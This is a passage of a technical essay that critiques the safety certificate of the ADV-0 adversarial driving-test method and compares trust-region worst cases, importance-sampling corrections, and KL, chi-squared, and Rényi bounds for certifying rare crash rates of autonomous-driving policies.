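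The proof then uses Pinsker's inequality to replace the total variation with √(KL/2). Because the divergence differs from scene to scene, the proof averages these square roots. By Jensen's inequality, their average is at most √(average KL/2), so the proof can use the average KL divergence instead, though this loosens the bound. If the divergence is 0.2 nats in half of the scenes and zero in the rest, the average of the square roots is 0.16, while √(average KL/2) is 0.22.

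The result is Theorem B.6, a lower limit on the reward in real traffic:

J(real) ≥ J(adv) − √2 × γ × V_max / (1 − γ) × √KL

The safety certificate, Theorem B.8, applies the same argument to costs. If the policy's expected total cost against the adversary is at most δ, and no step costs more than C_max, then

J_C(real) ≤ δ + √2 × γ × C_max / (1 − γ)² × √KL

J_C is the expected total cost, discounted in the same way as the reward. KL is the divergence of the adversary's generator from the prior, averaged over scenes.

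### Where the road drops out of the proof

The certificate is stated as a bound on cost in real traffic, but its right-hand side contains only the adversary and the prior. To connect them, the proof of Theorem B.6 assumes that the prior closely approximates real traffic because it was trained on a large collection of recorded driving. The proof then substitutes the prior for real traffic, with no error term for the approximation. The theorem therefore gives a valid limit on the cost in the prior's traffic, and applies to real traffic only if the prior matches it exactly. A bound for real traffic would have to add the total variation between the prior and real traffic to the total variation between the adversary and the prior, as in the two-step argument of the previous section.

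Theorem B.6 does not support the remark that follows it, which extends the guarantee to any P_real in the trust region of the prior, including rare and dangerous traffic. If the adversary is identical to the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the penalty disappears, so the extended guarantee would mean that no distribution in the trust region is worse for the policy than the prior. The merging example from the first section contradicts this. Its real traffic lies within 0.005 nats of the prior, but the car collides in 0.9% of real encounters, compared with 0.49% under the prior.

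The theorem gives its strongest guarantee when the adversary is identical to the prior. For a fixed policy, a more damaging adversary lowers J(adv) and usually increases the divergence, both of which weaken the guarantee. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer an adversarial test to an ordinary one. The paper does say that its training procedure is a practical substitute for improving the bound and does not optimise it directly.

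The remark is easy to repair. If the adversary and the road both lie within a KL divergence of ρ from the prior, each is within a total variation of √(ρ/2) of it, so the two are at most 2√(ρ/2) apart. This doubles the penalty at a given radius. The developer must also justify the radius for the road separately, because the training penalty keeps only the adversary close to the prior.

The paper's appendix calls the trust region "a strong assumption" but a necessary one for simulators built from data, and it limits the guarantee to dangerous events that are physically plausible under the pretrained generator. However, plausibility is a much weaker condition than a small divergence. In the merging example, suppose half of all real encounters were sharp cut-ins, 5% were comfortable merges, and in the remaining 45% the other car stayed in its lane. The prior can produce all of these scenarios,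 but this traffic's divergence from the prior is about 1.6 nats, over 300 times that of the real traffic in the original example.

### How large the penalty is

All of the reinforcement learning algorithms in the ADV-0 experiments use γ = 0.99. With a cost of at most 1 per step, the penalty in the certificate is

√2 × 0.99 / 0.01² × √KL ≈ 14,000 × √KL

The total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even for a policy that incurs the maximum cost at every step. So the certificate is vacuous whenever the KL divergence is above about 0.00005 nats.

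The adversary's actual divergence must be far higher, as the paper's crash rates show. Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in 15.9% of held-out scenes when the other cars repeated their recorded movements, and in 28.9% against the adversary. Suppose that replayed traffic stands in for the prior. Recording only whether each drive ended in a crash cannot increase the KL divergence, so the full divergence is at least

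0.289 ln(0.289/0.159) + 0.711 ln(0.711/0.841) ≈ 0.053 nats

At 0.053 nats the penalty is about 3,200, or 32 times the largest possible cost. The reward theorem gives no stronger a guarantee. A crash subtracts 10 points of reward, so R_max is at least 10 and the penalty is at least 140,000 × √KL. The policies averaged 44.6 points against the adversary, so at the same KL the theorem would guarantee only that they average at least about −32,000.

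Replay is an imperfect substitute for the prior, since a recorded path is not a draw from the generator. Another comparison in the paper comes closer, because it uses the original generator, choosing paths by its own scores. A policy trained only on replayed traffic collided in 12.5% of scenes against that generator and in 40.7% against adversaries that ADV-0 had fine-tuned. The same calculation gives a KL divergence of at least 0.25 nats.

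These figures describe the traffic in the tests, which also reflects a selection step. The theorem's KL divergence compares the generators before that step. In testing, ADV-0 picks whichever of the 32 proposed paths looks most harmful, which moves the test distribution further from the prior. If the 32 paths were independent draws with no ties, the chosen path would be among the most harmful tenth or so of all paths 97% of the time, and the total variation from selection alone would be 0.87. The generator deliberately spreads out its proposals, so they are not independent and the true figure will differ, but a certificate based on these tests would still have to account for the selection.

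The paper lists a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps but doesn't define the term. It cannot simply be the generator's divergence from the prior, because the table also gives 0.11 and 0.18 for two methods that never update their generators. If 0.27 nats were the right figure for the certificate, the penalty would be about 7,300.

Some of this excess is easy to remove. The factor of 2 in Lemma B.5 is right for rewards, which can be negative, but costs are never negative, so their range is half as wide. The theorem also assumes that a drive never ends, but an ADV-0 scene lasts at most 90 steps and ends at the first crash. If a crash is the only cost, the total is at most 1. The bracket at each step is then at most the total variation, and the discounted steps add up to a factor of 59. A divergence of 0.053 nats allows a total variation of up to 0.16, so the penalty would still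 be 9.6 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

Discounting also makes it harder to get a crash rate from the certificate, which limits only the discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash after 80 steps adds only 0.45 to that cost. Over a 90-step scene, the crash rate can be nearly two and a half times the discounted cost.

### One random draw per drive

The horizon factor is appropriate if new mismatches can arise at each step, as they can when a simulator models tyres or sensor noise slightly inaccurately.

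In ADV-0, by contrast, the method draws a scene and one path for the adversarial vehicle at the start of each drive. In the evaluations, the vehicle then follows this path whatever the tested car does. The paper's theory also treats the traffic as deterministic once the path is chosen. Each drive therefore has one random draw, the scenario, which consists of the scene and the path. If the prior and the adversary would choose the same path, the whole drive is the same in both kinds of traffic.

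Lemma B.5 does not handle this case correctly. It applies the overall total variation between generators at every state along the drive, as if the generator drew a new path each time. In fact, the generator draws each path once, and the earlier part of a path gives information about the rest. Suppose the two generators differ only in what a vehicle does after drifting towards the lane marking, which happens in 1% of drives. The overall total variation is then at most 0.01. But once the vehicle has drifted, one generator might always make it cut in and the other always make it pull back, so the total variation between their next moves at that state is 1. The final inequality still holds for the prior's traffic, because comparing whole scenarios gives a tighter bound that implies it.

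That tighter limit is the total variation bound from the previous section, applied to the adversary and the prior. It has no factor for the length of the drive, and no discounting. With the figures above,

R(P_prior) ≤ 0.289 + √(0.053/2) ≈ 0.45

The table compares the penalties at a divergence of 0.053 nats. The last column gives the divergence at which the penalty alone reaches the largest possible cost.

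| Bound | Penalty | Largest possible cost | Vacuous above (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published certificate | 3,200 | 100 | 0.00005 |
| Without the extra factor of 2 | 1,600 | 100 | 0.0002 |
| Step by step, 90 steps, ending at a crash | 9.6 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Whole scenarios | 0.16 | 1 | 2 |

The limit of 0.45 is optimistic because 0.053 nats is the smallest divergence compatible with the two crash rates. For the policy that collided in 40.7% of adversarial scenes, the divergence is at least 0.25 nats, so the limit would be no lower than 0.76. If the selection step added a total variation of 0.87, a limit based on the adversarial tests would exceed 1 and be vacuous even without the horizon factor. These limits also apply only to the prior's traffic. A developer can measure the crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic directly, as the ADV-0 experiments did with replayed traffic, where the rate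 was 15.9%.

The crash rates are averages over 30 policies, trained using six algorithms with five random seeds each. The algorithms' average crash rates against the adversary ranged from 26.0% to 32.3%. But a certificate has to apply to a single policy, and the test set has only 100 scenes. If one policy crashed in 29 of them, the 95% binomial upper limit on its crash rate would be about 37%, before allowing for any change in traffic.

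Other theoretical work on simulation also treats a mismatch as fixed for a whole drive. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studies a training method that draws physical parameters such as friction at random at the start of each episode and then keeps them constant. It compares the resulting policy with the best possible policy for the real environment. The shortfall in total reward grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the episode's length if the simulator has a finite number of clearly distinct settings, and roughly with the square root of the length if the settings are not clearly distinct. To achieve this, the policy needs a memory so that it can work out from experience which setting it is in.

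These results avoid the quadratic horizon factor, but they need an assumption about reality too. Chen and colleagues assume that the real environment is one of the simulator's settings. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) makes the same assumption when fitting the distribution of settings to recorded real data. It also requires the fitted simulator to give a positive probability to every transition in that data. Under these and some further conditions, it proves that the fitted distribution converges to the true setting as the data grow. Neither result applies to roads that behave in ways the simulator cannot reproduce.

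### Tests on dangerous scenes from real recordings

The ADV-0 paper also tests its policies on dangerous traffic that no adversary generated. For this test, its authors searched 500 further segments of the Waymo dataset, none of which the policies had seen in training, for scenes of four kinds:

- the time to collision between the recorded car and another road user falls below 0.4 seconds;
- two road users pass through the same spot less than a second apart;
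- a vehicle brakes harder than 4 m/s² or changes its acceleration very abruptly;
- the movements belong to one of the two rarest of ten groups that a clustering algorithm found.

The paper lists these categories as 7.4%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 5.2% of the set. If the percentages refer to the 500 segments, the categories contain only 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes.

The policies drove through two versions of these scenes, one where the surrounding cars repeated their recorded movements and one where they could respond to the tested car by following standard rules for keeping distance and changing lanes. The table shows results with responsive traffic, averaged over the four categories. CAT is an earlier adversary that picks the path most likely to cause a collision, and the hand-written attack steers a vehicle into the tested car's path.

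| Policy trained against | Smallest time to collision | Near-miss rate | Share of time needing hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 0.99 s | 63% | 34% |
| CAT | 0.83 s | 83% | 45% |
| Hand-written attack | 0.86 s | 74% | 49% |
| Replayed traffic only | 0.59 s | 90% | 70% |

Hard braking here means that the car would have to decelerate at more than 6 m/s² to avoid a collision. Policies trained with ADV-0 did best on all three measures. With replayed surrounding traffic, they again had the fewest near misses, at 61%, but policies trained on the hand-written attack had a slightly longer average time to collision, 1.60 seconds against 1.53. On ordinary replayed scenes, ADV-0's policies crashed 15.9% of the time, compared with 20.9% for policies trained only on replayed traffic. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that ADV-0's training helps.

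The tests on dangerous scenes provide much weaker support for the certificate. The paper reports no crash rates for them. It defines a near miss as a drive that comes within half a metre or one second of a collision without colliding, so a policy could lower its near-miss rate by crashing more often. The other measures make that an unlikely explanation here, but they don't provide a failure rate to compare with the bound.

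As the paper points out, the drives also took place in MetaDrive, with simulated sensors and vehicle dynamics. The scenes come from the same dataset as the recordings used to train the prior. They can show how a policy handles rare events in that dataset, but they provide little evidence of how far the prior is from traffic in places or conditions the dataset does not cover.

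## What does an adversary add to ordinary simulation?

If a simulator's ordinary traffic matched real traffic exactly, a developer could estimate the real failure rate by running the car in that traffic and counting the collisions. An adversarial test would only give a worse estimate, because a penalty for the distance between the adversary and the prior must be added to its failure rate. In the merging example, 10,000 ordinary runs gave an upper limit of 2.63% on the real failure rate, while 10,000 adversarial runs gave 50.8%.

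An adversary is useful when real traffic may differ from the prior, because it can search for the worst traffic that the developer considers possible. The failure rate in that traffic is an upper bound on the real failure rate, with no added penalty for the sim-to-real gap. An adversary can also make rare failures frequent enough to count, and a correction then recovers the failure rate in ordinary simulated traffic.

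### The worst case in a trust region

Suppose a developer assumes that P_real lies within a KL divergence of ρ from the prior. The real failure rate then cannot exceed the policy's highest failure rate over all distributions in this trust region. If an adversary attains that highest rate, the developer can use it as an upper bound on the real failure rate and needs to allow only for sampling error.

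This reasoning comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a field that judges decisions by how they perform under the worst distribution in a set. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers the set used here, all distributions within a given KL divergence of a nominal one. Researchers in the field usually want to choose the best decision, but in testing the policy is already fixed, so the tester only has to find the worst distribution.

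That distribution has a simple form. As before, r(s) is the policy's failure rate in scenario s. For any positive number τ, define

P_τ(s) = P_prior(s) × exp(r(s)/τ) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r(s)/τ) under the prior, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small τ shifts the traffic strongly towards harmful scenarios, and a large τ leaves it close to the prior. ADV-0's ideal adversary has the same form, with lost reward in place of r(s).

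No other distribution at the same divergence from the prior is worse for the policy. To see this, take any distribution P and write out its divergence from P_τ. The logarithm splits the definition above into three terms:

KL(P‖P_τ) = KL(P‖P_prior) − R(P)/τ + ln Z

A KL divergence is never negative, so

R(P) ≤ τ × KL(P‖P_prior) + τ ln Z

Every P in the trust region therefore has a failure rate of at most τρ + τ ln Z. The failure rate equals this bound if P is P_τ and its divergence from the prior is exactly ρ, so the worst distribution is the P_τ on the edge of the region. The table gives this distribution for the merging example at three radii.

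| Radius ρ (nats) | τ | Stays in its lane | Merges | Cuts in sharply | Worst failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.52 | 0.888 | 0.091 | 0.021 | 0.95% |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.856 | 0.089 | 0.055 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.702 | 0.076 | 0.222 | 8.9% |

The real traffic in the example has a divergence of 0.0046 nats from the prior, so it lies inside the smallest of these regions. Its failure rate of 0.9% is just below the region's worst case of 0.95%. Adding Pinsker's limit to the failure rate under the prior would give a bound of 5.5% for the same region.

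The limit depends heavily on the radius: raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 nats raises the limit more than ninefold.

### Computing the worst case from ordinary runs

The inequality above holds for every τ, so the developer can use whichever τ makes it tightest:

R(P_real) ≤ smallest value over τ of [τρ + τ ln (average of exp(r(s)/τ) under the prior)]

This dual formula replaces a search over all possible kinds of traffic with a search over one number. Its only average is taken under the prior, so a developer can estimate the worst case from ordinary simulated runs, without building an adversary. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), a paper on decision-making with costly information, proves a similar reduction for a family of divergences.

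A badly chosen τ makes the limit too high, never too low. At a radius of 0.005, τ = 1 gives 1.08% and τ = 0.1 gives 4.4%, compared with 0.95% for the best choice. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) shows that the problem is convex when there are finitely many scenarios, which makes the best τ easy to find. In some control problems, the worst case can be written explicitly. In *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of $\mathcal{H}_2$ Synthesis* (2026), the nominal disturbances are Gaussian, and the worst ones are also Gaussian but with a different spread.

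Sampling error can still make the estimate too low. The largest values of exp(r(s)/τ) come from the most harmful scenarios, which are usually rare. If a developer draws 200 scenarios from the prior in the merging example, there is a 13% chance that none is a sharp cut-in. The highest failure rate in the sample is then 1%, so the estimated worst case cannot exceed 1% at any radius, although the true value at 0.5 nats is 8.9%.

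A certificate therefore needs an upper confidence limit on the average. Suppose the collision rate within each scenario is known, and 100 of 10,000 scenarios are sharp cut-ins. The 95% upper limit on their share is 1.18%, which raises the worst case at 0.5 nats from 8.9% to 9.4%.

In practice a developer sees only whether each run ended in a collision. Using that outcome, 0 or 1, in place of r(s) gives a higher but still valid limit, because the worst case then also includes unlucky random choices by the policy. This higher limit depends only on the radius and the overall failure rate under the prior.

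### Why a learned adversary does not certify

The adversary in the merging example has a divergence of 0.67 nats from the prior and produces a failure rate of 8.3%. The worst traffic at that divergence has 66% of cars staying in their lane, 7% merging and 27% cutting in sharply, and it makes the policy fail in 10.9% of encounters. The adversary falls short of this rate because it also makes comfortable merges more than three times as common, and these rarely end in a collision. A developer who reported 8.3% as the limit for this trust region would be wrong, and could not detect the error from the 10,000 adversarial runs.

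Any adversary inside the region gives a failure rate at or below the worst case, so an imperfect search understates the danger. The dual formula gives an upper bound on the worst case, which is too high when τ is chosen imperfectly. If an adversary's failure rate comes close to that upper bound, the search has found nearly the worst traffic in the region.

Learned adversaries in realistic simulators can fall much further short, as GOOSE did when it caused fewer collisions than replayed traffic. One reason is that a policy may fail in several unrelated ways. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car with a noisy sensor crossing a four-way intersection where a second vehicle could arrive from any side. They ran plain simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks to learn what the failures looked like.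 The runs produced 1,892 collisions in 2.5 million when the other vehicle came from the north, but only 1,028 in 707.2 million when it came from the south, a rate about 500 times lower.

Wang and colleagues then trained a generator to produce sensor errors that cause collisions. They scored it on how often it succeeded and on coverage, meaning how much of the variety in the true set its collisions captured. They needed both scores because a generator could cause a collision in every run and still miss most of the ways the car fails. But measuring coverage requires a reference set of failures, which a developer lacks when the system rarely fails.

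Other adversaries err in the opposite direction. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating scenarios from real crashes, describes the traffic from earlier generators as too aggressive to be realistic. Such an adversary may leave the trust region, and its failure rate may then be higher or lower than the worst case within that region.

Training with a fixed penalty τ can also weaken the test as the policy improves, because the region that τ covers depends on the policy. ADV-0 fixes τ, and *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) gives a practical reason to do so, which is that a fixed radius requires solving for the matching penalty again each time the problem changes. In the merging example, τ = 0.12 corresponds to a radius of 0.5 nats. If an improved policy crashes half as often in every scenario, the ideal adversary with the same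 τ moves only 0.04 nats from the prior. The failure rate under this adversary falls from 8.9% to 1.1%, but the worst case within 0.5 nats falls only to 4.5%, so much of the apparent improvement comes from the weaker test.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes the same distinction for software in general. One of its examples is an aircraft's terrain warning that sounds too late for some combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. Finding that combination proves that the fault exists, but a certification authority also needs to know how often aircraft meet those conditions. A search that finds no such combination answers that question only if it is exhaustive, as when a solver proves that no input in a region can cause a failure.

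### Correcting for the adversary's choices

An adversary can help to measure the failure rate in ordinary simulated traffic if the tester corrects for how often it produces each scenario. The method is importance sampling. Each failure counts with a weight, the likelihood ratio P_prior(s)/P_adv(s), so that a failure in a scenario the adversary made twenty times as common counts as a twentieth of a failure:

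R(P_prior) = average under P_adv of [P_prior(s)/P_adv(s) × failure]

where "failure" is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The adversary's probability cancels when one writes out the average, which leaves the failure rate under the prior. This requires the adversary to give a positive probability to every scenario in which the policy can fail under the prior.

In the merging example, 10,000 adversarial runs produce about 30 collisions in comfortable merges and 800 in sharp cut-ins. The weights are 0.09/0.30 = 0.3 and 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, so the corrected count is 30 × 0.3 + 800 × 0.05 = 49. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.49%, the correct rate for ordinary simulated traffic. The standard error is 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for 10,000 ordinary runs, so ordinary testing would need about eleven times as many runs for the same precision.

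The weights can make the estimate unreliable when the adversary rarely produces a scenario. Suppose an adversary has learned to cut in sharply half the time and to merge comfortably with a probability of only 0.0001. A merge then has a weight of 900. In a test of 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that no merge ends in a collision, and the estimate is then about 0.40% instead of 0.49%. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single such collision adds 9 percentage points. The estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average over many tests, but almost every test understates the failure rate while appearing precise.

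Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. For a failure rate, the natural target is the prior restricted to scenarios that end in failure. If the policy is deterministic, this target's divergence from the prior is ln(1/R(P_prior)). Ordinary simulation samples from the prior, so it needs about 1/R(P_prior) runs, or a million for a failure rate of one in a million. A good adversary needs fewer runs because it samples from a distribution closer to the target.

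*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies this threshold to rare events and gives a case where the KL divergence is finite but the mean squared error of the estimate is infinite. Extremely rare, extremely large weights can cause this, so a moderate KL divergence doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate.

The problem grows with scenario length because KL divergence adds up over independent parts. If an adversary's choices for 100 road users each diverge from the target by 0.1 nats, the total is 10 nats, and exp(10) is about 22,000. Liu and Feng cite this kind of inefficiency as one reason many tests have been limited to short scenes with few vehicles.

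### Reported speed-ups

An early driving application, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao et al., 2016), covered a single manoeuvre. It generated unsafe cut-ins from skewed statistics of human driving and reported that 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million ordinary miles.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, extended the approach to continuous motorway traffic by interfering as little as possible. At each one-second step, for every manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle, their program multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the estimated probability that it leads to a crash with the tested car. The program then adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with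 the highest total becomes the adversary for that step, unless all the totals are zero. Its manoeuvre comes from a mixture of normal driving and dangerous choices, and every other vehicle drives normally.

Vehicles that drive normally have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they don't change the weights. The program altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the tested car, or about six per mile. The correction also requires every possible manoeuvre to have a nonzero probability, and keeping some normal driving in the mixture ensures this.

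One of the two simulated cars had an accident in 4.6% of its 400-metre test drives. After reweighting, its accident rate was one per 1.54 million miles, nearly 300,000 times lower. The table shows how many drives each method needed to estimate the accident rate to within 30%.

| Tested car | Ordinary traffic | With adversary | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
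| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

The speed-up depends on how well the program predicts what will endanger the tested car. Feng and colleagues treated the car as a black box and used standard models of human-like driving as stand-ins, so testing would speed up less for a car with unusual weaknesses. The speed-up also depends on the share of normal driving in the mixture. In repeated tests of the second car, the average number of drives ranged from about 2,300 to 9,400 across three settings of this share.

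*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained the background vehicles with reinforcement learning instead. Training skipped the moments when nothing dangerous could happen, which make up most of driving. Liu's poster on that work reports an efficiency gain of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

### From an estimate to a certificate

These speed-ups are for estimates, and a certificate also needs a confidence limit that holds for a finite number of tests. The binomial limit no longer applies, because weighted failures are not all worth the same. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a replacement. With confidence 1 − β,

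R(P_prior) ≤ m + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

where n is the number of tests, m and V are the average and sample variance of the weighted outcomes, and W is the largest weight that any scenario can have. To keep W small, they draw each test from the adversary with probability α and from the nominal distribution otherwise. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α).

In the merging example, an equal mix of the adversary and the prior caps the weights at 2. A typical batch of 10,000 tests then gives a 95% limit of 0.49% + 0.08% + 0.17% = 0.74%. Although their estimate was less precise, 10,000 ordinary runs gave a lower limit of 0.63%. This is because the last term of the formula raises the limit by more than the adversary's added precision lowers it.

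For a 95% limit, that last term is at least 8.6/n, however good the adversary is, while n ordinary runs without a failure give a limit of 3/n. A sharper formula could narrow the difference, but it could not make testing thousands of times faster. Suppose the policy has a weakness that the adversary has not learned to target, in scenarios with a total probability of one in a million under the prior. Only tests drawn from the prior could expose it, and a tester would need about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If nothing is known about where a policy fails, a small number of tests cannot rule out such a weakness.

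When failures are more common, the method can do better. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated cruise control that has to brake behind another car. Their limit's excess over the true failure rate shrank roughly as 1/n, while the binomial limit's excess shrank as 1/√n.

Proving that part of a program is safe can reduce the number of test runs needed. Ray and Thakkar calculate that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion at 95% confidence by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a solver proves the program safe on inputs that make up 99.9% of the probability, three million failure-free runs on the remaining inputs are enough. However, solvers often fail on complex arithmetic and loops, and a driving policy in a traffic simulator has a lot of both.

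They also warn against stopping a test as soon as the interval looks narrow enough, because ordinary confidence limits assume the number of runs was fixed in advance. Feng and colleagues report how many drives it took for the estimated precision to reach a threshold, so their counts measure efficiency and do not certify anything.

### Still a rate under the prior

In this literature, "unbiased" means unbiased for the simulator's ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), for example, defines the crash rate it estimates as the probability of a crash under the naturalistic distribution. If the developer in the merging example knew the true shares on the road, weights based on those shares would reduce the 830 collisions to a weighted count of 90, which gives the correct real rate of 0.9%. Weights based on the prior give 0.49% instead,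 and running more tests makes that estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 0.9%.

A recent assessment of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, shows how much then depends on the prior. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which one vehicle at a time becomes the adversary and each run is weighted by the product of likelihood ratios over its time steps. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles over about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. At that rate, ordinary simulation would produce about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles, so there is little need for an accelerated test.

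The evidence for the prior is that its simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement partly results from tuning. Data on normal driving contain too few crashes to estimate how often they occur, so Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, then adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the frequencies of different crash types matched the records. The comparison also concerns crashes among human drivers. Autoware may brake or hesitate in ways that people do not, and the match provides little evidence about how real drivers would respond to such behaviour. The tests also fed the positions of other road users directly to the driving software, so they could not reveal failures of perception. Liu and colleagues list the sim-to-real gap among the most significant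 challenges for this kind of test.

In the merging example, reweighting removes the largest penalty from the adversarial certificates, the 40 percentage points added for the distance between adversary and prior. A developer can start from the reweighted limit of 0.74% and add only the 2 points for the distance between prior and road. This lowers the limit on the real failure rate from 50.8% to 2.74%.

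## How loose are these bounds when failures are rare?

The total variation bound adds a penalty to the simulated failure rate, and the penalty is the same however rarely the policy fails. In the merging example, the car fails in 0.49% of ordinary simulated encounters and the penalty is 2 percentage points, so the bound is about five times the simulated rate. The bound is far looser, relative to the failure rate, for serious crashes. Suppose a developer treats each mile as one scenario and wants to show that a car causes deaths no more often than US traffic as a whole. This requires a bound near 1 in 100 million, so the total variation between simulated and real miles would have to be below 10⁻⁸, even if the car never failed in simulation. If the developer relies on Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ nats.

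No traffic model comes close to this accuracy. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that its oncoming drivers signal their turns 50% of the time, while real drivers do so 50.000002% of the time. The total variation is then 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is too large even if the tested car ignores turn signals.

When failures are rare, a developer needs a bound proportional to the simulated failure rate, so that a safer policy gets a lower bound. Several bounds do this to some degree, but most need a stronger assumption about how real traffic differs from simulated traffic.

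### Keeping only the outcome of each run

A developer can get a much better limit from the KL divergence by skipping Pinsker's inequality. Write q for the simulated failure rate R(P_sim) and p for the real one, R(P_real). Recording only whether each run failed cannot increase the KL divergence, so

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P_real‖P_sim)

The left side is the KL divergence between the two failure probabilities. It grows as p rises above q, so a computer can quickly find the largest p that satisfies the inequality. No tighter limit follows from q and the KL divergence alone, because a distribution that makes all failing runs p/q times as common, and all others slightly rarer, has a failure probability of exactly p.

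With a trust region of radius 0.005, this exact inversion bounds the real failure rate in the merging example at 1.3%, while Pinsker's inequality gives 5.5%. If we start from the binomial limit of 0.63% instead of the true simulated rate, the bounds rise to 1.6% and 5.6%.

The difference grows as failures become rarer. With a simulated rate of 1 in 10,000 and a KL divergence of 0.01, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.071 and exact inversion gives 0.0038. A textbook by Seldin (2026), *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, contains a refined version of Pinsker's inequality that helps to explain this. For p above q it implies

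p ≤ q + √(2q × KL) + 2 × KL

When q is tiny, the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence rather than its square root. In this example the formula gives 0.022, which is looser than exact inversion but easy to compute by hand. Seldin also uses the binary KL divergence for sampling error. After n runs, the divergence of the observed failure rate from the true one is at most ln(1/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ. If no runs fail, this gives the same result as the binomial limit.

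Exact inversion still gives a loose limit when failures are very rare. With a simulated rate of 1 in 100 million and the same KL divergence of 0.01, the limit is 0.00096, or 96,000 times the simulated rate. Making the policy 10,000 times safer in simulation lowers the limit only by a factor of four. This is because making rare failures c times as common adds only about q × (c ln c − c + 1) to the KL divergence, where q is the simulated rate. When q is 10⁻⁸, even a huge c adds very little. To guarantee that real failures are at most twice as common as simulated ones, the developer would need a KL divergence below 4 × 10⁻⁹ nats, which is far less strict than the 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ required by Pinsker's inequality but still extremely strict.

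### Giving large likelihood ratios more weight

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a very large ratio in a very rare scenario hardly affects it. Other divergences average higher powers of the ratio. Let L(s) = P_real(s)/P_sim(s). The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (L − 1)² over scenarios drawn from the simulator. The gap between the failure rates is the average of (L − 1) × (r − q), where r(s) is again the policy's failure rate in scenario s. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this average to √χ² times the standard deviation of r, which gives

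R(P_real) ≤ q + √(χ² × q(1 − q))

In the merging example, χ² is 0.012 and the limit is 1.2%. With χ² at 0.01, the limit is 0.11% for a simulated failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and 0.001% for a rate of 1 in 100 million. The penalty now shrinks as the policy gets safer, but only with the square root of the failure rate. At a simulated rate of 1 in 100 million, real failures could still be 1,000 times as common as simulated ones.

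To do better, a developer can use Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order α above 1. The Rényi divergence D_α is the logarithm of the average of L^α over simulated scenarios, divided by α(α − 1). Some authors divide by α − 1 only, so published values may differ by a factor of α. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, proved a bound on the probability of any event, which for failures becomes

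R(P_real) ≤ q^((α − 1)/α) × exp((α − 1) × D_α)

The exponent of q is 0.5 at order 2 and 0.9 at order 10, and it approaches 1 as α grows, so at high orders the limit is almost proportional to the simulated rate. With an order-10 divergence of 0.01, a simulated rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a limit of 2.7 in 10,000, and a rate of 1 in 100 million gives a limit of 7 in 100 million. Atar and colleagues developed the bound because the corresponding formula for KL divergence works well for ordinary probabilities but is not useful for rare events, where they say relative errors usually matter more than absolute ones.

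At low orders, the Rényi formula can be loose. Atar and Merhav (2014) note in *Information-Theoretic Applications of the Logarithmic Probability Comparison Bound* that it holds with equality when the real distribution is the simulated one restricted to the event, which in testing would mean that every real scenario ends in failure. When real traffic differs only slightly from the simulator, the chi-squared formula gives a tighter limit from the same information. For example, an order-2 divergence of 0.01 corresponds to χ² of about 0.02. At a simulated failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the Rényi formula then gives a limit of 0.010 on the real failure rate, while the chi-squared formula gives 0.0015.

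### Two errors with the same KL divergence

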